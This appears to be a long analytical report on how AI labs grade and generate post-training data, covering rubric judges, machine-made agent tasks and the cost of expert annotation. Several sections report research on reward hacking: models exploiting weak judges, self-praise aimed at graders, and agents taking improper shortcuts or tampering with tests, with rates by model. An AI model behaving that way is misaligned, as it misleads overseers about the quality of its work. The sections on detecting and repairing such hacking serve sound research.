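Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the checking models on 83% of criteria for medical answers, seemingly not far below the 92% for GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the model's apparent new progress was false. The judge's typical errors were to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely discussed the right topic.

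Scores on HealthBench confirmed the pattern. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model was still improving when it finished at 0.316. This adds to the doubt about the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which relied on the same weak judge.

Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. With the medical rubrics, the three checking models chose the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

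Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to content, disclaimers or formatting that should be present, and only 8.6% to correctness or to things the answer should avoid. The accountant's rubric for the chair invoice is similarly unbalanced, giving only 10 of its 100 points for not reporting false discrepancies. It is harder for an expert to list every way an answer might mislead than to list the facts it needs.

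These medical and science rubrics came from an automated collection, so rubrics written by experts might do better. The HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote, were somewhat more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and avoiding faults. The comparisons without rubrics were also made by models, which may have their own biases. But the same three models reached opposite conclusions about the same answers with and without the rubric, which is hard to explain by poor judging.

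### Reward hacking by agents

Agents that use software have more ways to cheat than models that only write answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports how often models took improper shortcuts in tasks that required tools. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with automatic checks. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's training, had a rate of 0.6%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). This suggests that reinforcement learning made cheating more common, but the comparison covers only two models.

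*BAITBENCH* (2026) found much higher rates in machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. Judge models reviewed the submitted solutions, and 57.1% of their verdicts were reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because it often failed to run any experiments. In the runs where it ran experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The two benchmarks offered different shortcuts and counted different behaviour, so their results don't show that Claude went from never cheating in version 4.5 to cheating three-quarters of the time in version 4.6. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such rates, since exploiting a reward model is quite different from tampering with the software that runs a test. Both benchmarks also tested finished models, so they don't show how often the environments a lab buys reward cheating during training.

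### Repairing the graders

Telling a model not to cheat helps only a little. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results lowered the cheating rate by about six percentage points. Fixing flaws in the grader before training should work better, because the model then gains nothing from cheating.

Developers can check whether a program's tests accept wrong solutions by running them on solutions they have deliberately broken, as in *Veritas*. To find tests that reject correct solutions, they can collect several independent solutions and investigate any test that rejects solutions that agree with one another. Judge models can reduce the work of this search. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of judges caught 89% of tasks with known overly specific tests and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones. Someone still has to check that a loosened test doesn't accept wrong solutions.

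With rubrics, a stronger judge clearly reduces false credit but costs more to run. A lab can also stop training earlier, using a method that doesn't require another judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the model was to produce the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. Once this difference stopped shrinking, the model had usually stopped improving, even if the weak judge's scores were still rising.

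Other researchers change the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes finding and repairing faulty criteria before training begins. At Meta, He and colleagues added criteria against self-praise meant to impress the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Wang, Hao and colleagues, describes giving judges known biases so that researchers can see exactly when a model begins to exploit them and test whether a monitoring system detects it.

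### Why experts still compare whole answers

OpenAI sells access to judge models and commissioned HealthBench's rubrics, but it chose expert comparisons for GDPval, its test of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The work includes documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and can declare a tie.

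This method can detect faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. A consultant may notice that a presentation is technically complete but would embarrass her in front of a client. The method also provides a useful standard, since an employer can't tell from a rubric score of 66% whether the work is as good as a professional's.

Human comparisons are practical for evaluation because few are needed. Comparing one answer for each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks takes 1,320 judgements. Training in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment produced 320,000 answers in a single pass through the data, 16 for each of 20,000 medical questions.

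Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader for 220 of the tasks, which they released publicly. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. In its SWE-bench audit, OpenAI called grading by trained reviewers "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Labs may therefore keep paying experts to compare answers even if they stop training on those comparisons, although they would need far fewer.

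### Flattery and length

Rubrics should reduce the incentive to flatter. An annotator who enjoys a compliment may choose the answer that contains it, and the reward model will learn from that choice. The accountant's rubric neither adds nor subtracts points for praising the user's question, so flattery would help only if it influenced the judge model. This argument is reasonable, but none of these experiments tests it by comparing flattery after training on rubrics and on preference labels.

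The evidence on length is much less favourable to rubrics. Preference labels helped make ChatGPT wordy, and rubrics had a similar effect in the Scale AI experiment, though for a different reason. Answers earned more points by covering more topics, so they became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

A lab can correct a rubric more easily than a reward model, but it can't discover the problem from the rubric score alone. Mahmoud and colleagues found it by comparing whole answers.

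Some researchers now combine the two methods. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system in which a judge model looks at two answers, writes criteria for the differences between them, and compares the answers on each criterion. Programs separately check requirements such as length and format. Jia and colleagues report that this system trained better models than a conventional reward model did. They used about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, but only to refine the general instructions for writing criteria. The judge model made all the comparisons used in training.

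## Published training methods and machine-made tasks

Alibaba's judge model made comparisons that annotators would once have made, and models now produce much of the other post-training material too. The best evidence comes from the long technical reports that Chinese developers publish with their models. These reports describe the training in some detail and occasionally give the number of tasks, but they rarely state what the developer paid for.

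### DeepSeek's task counts

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives unusually precise numbers. DeepSeek trained this model on about 85,000 tasks that required it to use tools.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real search tools | models |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | real code repositories | GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real programming notebook | the internet |
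| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | machine-made | models |

DeepSeek made the 24,667 coding tasks itself from public code, using an agent built on its own model to install each project and get its tests running. Buying them would have cost between $5 million and $49 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that founders quoted to Barber and Denain.

The general tasks are fewer, but they are closer to what environment vendors sell. An agent made each one as follows:

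1. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent collects data from the internet and stores it in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for looking things up in that database.
3. It proposes an easy task, along with one program that solves it and another that checks the solution. The solving program can reach the data only through the tools, as a model in training would have to. If the check rejects the solution, the agent revises one program or the other.
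4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

DeepSeek then had its model attempt each task 100 times and discarded any that it never solved. Buyers demand a similar minimum pass rate from vendors, though most set it slightly higher. The filtering left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, or only two or three per environment, whereas an imitation of Excel can support hundreds.

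In one of these tasks, a user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, and both restaurants need at least four stars. Finding an itinerary that meets all the conditions takes a lot of searching, but a short program can check whether a proposed one does.

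DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of the general tasks. V3.2-Exp, the earlier version that generated the tasks, solved 12% on the first attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%. A model can make tasks that it can't reliably solve, because it builds each task and its solution together.

In another experiment, DeepSeek started with V3.2 as it was before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the generated general tasks. Its scores improved substantially on three tests of tool use, including τ²-Bench, the customer-service test that Surge AI also used. Reinforcement learning on only code and search tasks did not improve those scores. The result suggests that machine-made tasks can produce gains on unfamiliar software similar to those from experts' tasks in Surge's experiment. It doesn't show whether machine-made tasks work as well, because the two companies trained different models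 on different amounts of data.

### Reward models and their replacements

DeepSeek has gradually moved away from reward models like the one it used for R1. For V3.2, a judge model graded answers to general requests using a separate rubric for each request.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which it notes require extensive human annotation. Programs still grade work that is easy to check. For other work, the model in training judges its own attempts using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this method works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

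DeepSeek's explanation of the method doesn't give the number of annotations or identify who wrote the rubrics, so it is hard to tell how much human work the method saves. The method also risks missing the model's own errors. A model that doesn't know a dose is dangerous may recommend it when writing an answer and then approve that answer when judging it. Training the model to judge could reduce such errors, but only if something outside the model, such as the human annotations, exposes them.

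Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had adopted a similar approach a year earlier. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes producing data for agents and reinforcement learning at large scale, in both real and synthetic environments. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on Moonshot's report, adds that Moonshot starts with tool specifications, then creates agents and tasks, and finally simulates attempts at the tasks. Moonshot runs real code where it needs to know that a result is correct. For creative writing and other subjective requests, the model uses rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers, so training still depends on preferences, but the model supplies them. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on a much larger successor, again emphasises reinforcement learning in post-training.

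The table compares how three developers grade open-ended answers and where their tasks for agents come from.

| Model | Grader for open-ended answers | Source of agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | judge model with a rubric for each request | GitHub, the web and machine-made environments |
| DeepSeek-V4 | the model itself, with rubrics | a process adapted from V3.2 |
| Kimi K2 | the model itself, comparing pairs with rubrics | machine-made tools and tasks, with some real code |
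| GLM-5 | rules, reward models and judge models | GitHub, the web and machine-made tasks |

*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar change at the video company Kuaishou, which trains its agents on the outcomes of their actions instead of fixed labels for their answers. The agents practise with simulated software from more than 150 domains. As in the accounting example, a program checks the final state of the database, but Kuaishou also has a judge model decide whether the result is what the user wanted.

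### What Z.ai still gets from people

Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) gives more detail about human work. For reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, Z.ai used open data sets and others it developed with outside annotation vendors. It also worked with vendors on science and engineering questions that a model should answer using tools.

These purchases are surprising because mathematics already has an enormous supply of problems with known answers. Most of those problems have probably become too easy, which may explain the purchases. Z.ai kept only problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved.

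Z.ai also kept only problems that a stronger model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This is a cheap way to remove impossible problems, but it only works for a lab behind the frontier. If OpenAI's best model never solves a problem, OpenAI has no stronger model to try and may have to pay an expert to find out whether the problem is hard or flawed.

For open-ended requests, Z.ai wanted correct answers, a natural and empathetic manner, and high quality in particular kinds of work such as translation and role-playing. It combined three kinds of grader because each has different weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover very little. Trained reward models are efficient and give consistent scores, but they are easier to exploit than judge models, whose scores vary more. Z.ai has kept trained reward models, which DeepSeek abandoned, but it doesn't say whether it trained them on preference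 labels.

Z.ai also trains its model on answers written by human experts. It found that models trained only on machine-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic. OpenAI bought sample answers for InstructGPT to teach it how to respond at all, while Z.ai uses its human-written answers mainly to teach style.

None of the three aims is safety, so this part of Z.ai's method doesn't show whether preference labels are still important for safety. For tone and writing, Moonshot clearly still uses some form of preference training, and Z.ai still uses human examples. It is much less clear that either company needs a continuing supply of human preference labels.

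Z.ai relied much less on people for its agent tasks. It built more than 10,000 coding environments from thousands of repositories and used models to generate thousands of command-line tasks, some from examples and others from technical web pages. For the tasks generated from examples, a second agent used human-written rubrics to look for mismatched tests and possible shortcuts. This process uses an expert's rubric to improve thousands of tasks rather than to grade answers to a single task.

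To make web-search tasks, Z.ai had a model extract people, organisations and other entities from more than two million pages and link them in a graph. It then turned parts of the graph into questions that require several steps to answer. Z.ai dropped questions that a model without search tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, as well as those that a basic search agent could answer in a few steps. Another agent then checked that the remaining answers were correct and unique.

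### Turning code changes into tasks

DeepSeek and Z.ai made their coding tasks from the public history of software projects. As in SWE-bench Verified, the description of a problem becomes the instruction, and the tests that came with a programmer's fix become the grader.

To confirm that a task is valid, the developer runs the tests before and after applying the programmer's fix. At least one test that failed before must pass afterwards, because otherwise the tests can't distinguish the fix from doing nothing. Every test that passed before must still pass, because a new failure may mean the project isn't running properly in its new environment. For example, a task is valid if three of a project's 40 tests fail before the fix and all 40 pass afterwards.

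This check can't show whether the tests reject other correct solutions or accept incomplete ones, the faults that OpenAI's audit looked for. Z.ai tried to prevent some wrongful rejections by adding to the instructions any requirement the tests depend on, such as the name of a function, so that a model wouldn't have to guess it.

Most code changes don't produce a usable task. SWE-rebench, an open collection, began with about 450,000 changes. Filtering these and running the remaining candidates in containers (isolated copies of the software each project needs) left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the total. DeepSeek began with millions of changes and trained on 24,667 tasks, so its yield was probably closer to 1%.

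Discarding 95% of candidate tasks matters little when the raw material is free and agents do most of the work, but a vendor that paid people to write each task couldn't afford it. The method also depends on public records that combine a problem, a solution and tests, and accountants don't produce such records.

SWE-smith starts with a project whose tests all pass, inserts a bug, and keeps the result if at least one test now fails. The original code serves as the solution. A developer installs each project once and can then make many tasks from it, even if the project has few well-documented bugs. However, an inserted bug may not resemble the mistakes programmers make, and a person or a program still has to write a realistic description of the problem.

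Developers can also download tasks others have made. In July 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models and training tools, released more than 365,000 of them, 17 times as many as SWE-rebench. If the computing for each task cost $2,400, as Mechanize estimated for long software tasks, training on all of them would cost about $876 million. Many of the tasks are probably much cheaper to run, but a lab would still have to select those that suit its model. A large free supply therefore lowers the price of ordinary tasks more than the price of unusually good ones.

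### Rubrics from old preference labels

Rubrics are harder to generate automatically than coding tasks because there is no test suite to confirm that a rubric is right. Several research groups check rubrics against preference labels instead. They count a rubric as good if a judge model that follows it chooses the same answer as the person who labeled the pair.

CDRRM, a method from Liu and colleagues, turns the differences between preferred and rejected answers into criteria. A large model assesses both answers, quoting the parts of each that support its assessment, and writes a rubric. The model then judges the answers again using only the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the result contradicts the original label. They used 3,000 preference pairs to train a smaller model to write rubrics and another 3,000 to train a judge, all from existing public collections.

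The table compares two versions with conventional reward models. The hard part of RM-Bench pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one that is longer or better formatted.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard part | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 92.5% | 46.6% | 79.9% |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70B | 95.1% | 44.8% | 81.4% |
| CDRRM, 8B, untrained judge | 90.4% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
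| CDRRM, 14B, trained judge | 92.8% | 83.4% | 88.3% |

The conventional reward models scored higher than the 8B version on RewardBench but worse than random guessing on the hard part of RM-Bench. Written criteria seem to reduce the effect of presentation on a judge's choices. However, both benchmarks test choosing between answers, and more accurate choices don't always lead to better models after training.

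A drawback of the check against labels is that it removes pairs for which the judge can't reach the person's verdict from written criteria. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others may reflect judgements that people can't easily explain. A rubric writer trained on the remaining pairs therefore learns mainly from preferences that are easy to put into words. The check also can't detect false explanations, because if an annotator chose an answer for its length, a criterion about thoroughness would lead to the same choice.

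*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to generating and editing images. For each labelled pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics that explain the preference. A separate step checks whether applying each rubric reproduces the label. The model revises rubrics that fail and eventually discards them if they keep failing. Another model then combines the remaining rubrics into a single one for the whole task.

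With this rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with human choices on a large set of image pairs rose from 76.6% to 78.3%, and GPT-5's rose from 72.4% to 76.1%, slightly below the 76.9% of the best conventional reward model. The researchers also used the rubric to train an image model. The model produced two pictures for each request, and a judge rewarded the one it preferred. The model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the user asked for, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. One shared rubric was enough here, whereas Gunjal and colleagues found that a single rubric for all medical questions worked poorly. Image requests may have more in common with one another than medical questions do.

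In Open Rubric System, Jia and colleagues use their 2,000 or so labelled pairs only to refine the guideline for writing rubrics. Experts write the first version. A model then proposes additions, deletions and changes, and a judge tries each new version on the pairs. The versions that bring the judge's decisions closest to people's go on to the next round. The model that edits the guideline receives only the percentage of agreement, not the pairs, so it can't write criteria to fit particular examples.

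During training, the judge rates the difference between two answers on each criterion from −2 to 2. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, and answer A is much better on the first criterion, slightly worse on the second and equal on the third, its score is (5 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.7. Jia and colleagues pick one answer at random and compare the others with it, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. They report better results than open reward models on four benchmarks for judging answers.

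All three methods extract more from each preference label than a conventional reward model does. Two thousand labels would cost $2,600 at the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for crowdworkers, or $13,400 at the $6.70 estimated earlier for lawyers. Labs can also now convert their large stocks of labels from earlier years into rubrics without paying a vendor again, so a vendor of rubrics may be competing with labels it sold to the same lab in 2023.

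### Will automation replace expert work?

If models can write tasks, verifiers and rubrics, labs should eventually need fewer experts. In Scale AI's own experiment, a model with a good reference answer wrote medical rubrics that were about as useful as physicians'. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,000 to 3,000 items with machine-written rubrics, outperformed models trained on many times more data. Rubrics written by GPT-5 made the model's research more complete, while Gemini's gave the best balance between performance on research and on difficult reasoning questions.

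Small data sets also make expert-written rubrics affordable, so that result doesn't necessarily favour machine-written ones. At the earlier estimate of $2,115 for a lawyer's rubric, 1,000 to 3,000 rubrics would cost $2.1 million to $6.3 million, which a large lab could easily pay if the lawyers' rubrics were noticeably better than the machine-written ones. The savings from automation matter much more if labs really do order hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run.

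Defenders of expert work argue that experts will move on to harder and less documented problems. Lack of documentation is a better defence than difficulty, because DeepSeek's model could already generate difficult tasks, which it solved only 12% of the time. Machine-made tasks depend on records of what people already knew, such as bug fixes, web pages and preference labels. The trip planner's instructions also contain every rule that the verifier applies. In the accounting example, the model has to know which rules apply, and a real company may have unwritten ones, such as which suppliers it pays in full despite small discrepancies. An agent can't find those rules on the internet, although it could invent plausible ones.

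This argument is narrower than Foody's claim that demand for experts renews itself as long as people can do things that agents can't. A lab may be able to make difficult tasks without hiring anyone in fields that have good records and reliable checks. Demand for experts is safest in fields that have neither, but a lab would struggle to judge the experts' work there.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues for expert rubrics, which it says give a model separate feedback on skills such as following a workflow and communicating with a customer. It relies partly on Surge's experiment with the simulated parts seller, and notes that the gain of 11.4 percentage points was larger than the 7-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. But that experiment included no machine-written rubrics for comparison.

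The Chinese labs' purchases suggest that both views are partly right. Z.ai generated most of its agent tasks but went to vendors for difficult science questions. DeepSeek needed few annotations for V4, yet Huxiu found that DeepSeek had created a job for buying data. Purchases from vendors are an imperfect measure of expert work, because labs with in-house data teams can employ experts directly.

These labs may also be a poor guide to the American ones, which spend far more on data. Chinese developers can use stronger American models to test their problems or write their rubrics, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to work beyond what any outside model can do. That should make experts more valuable to the American labs. But they also have the most capable models for generating tasks, including unreleased ones. They don't publish counts like DeepSeek's or disclose what share of their tasks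 and rubrics people wrote, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.
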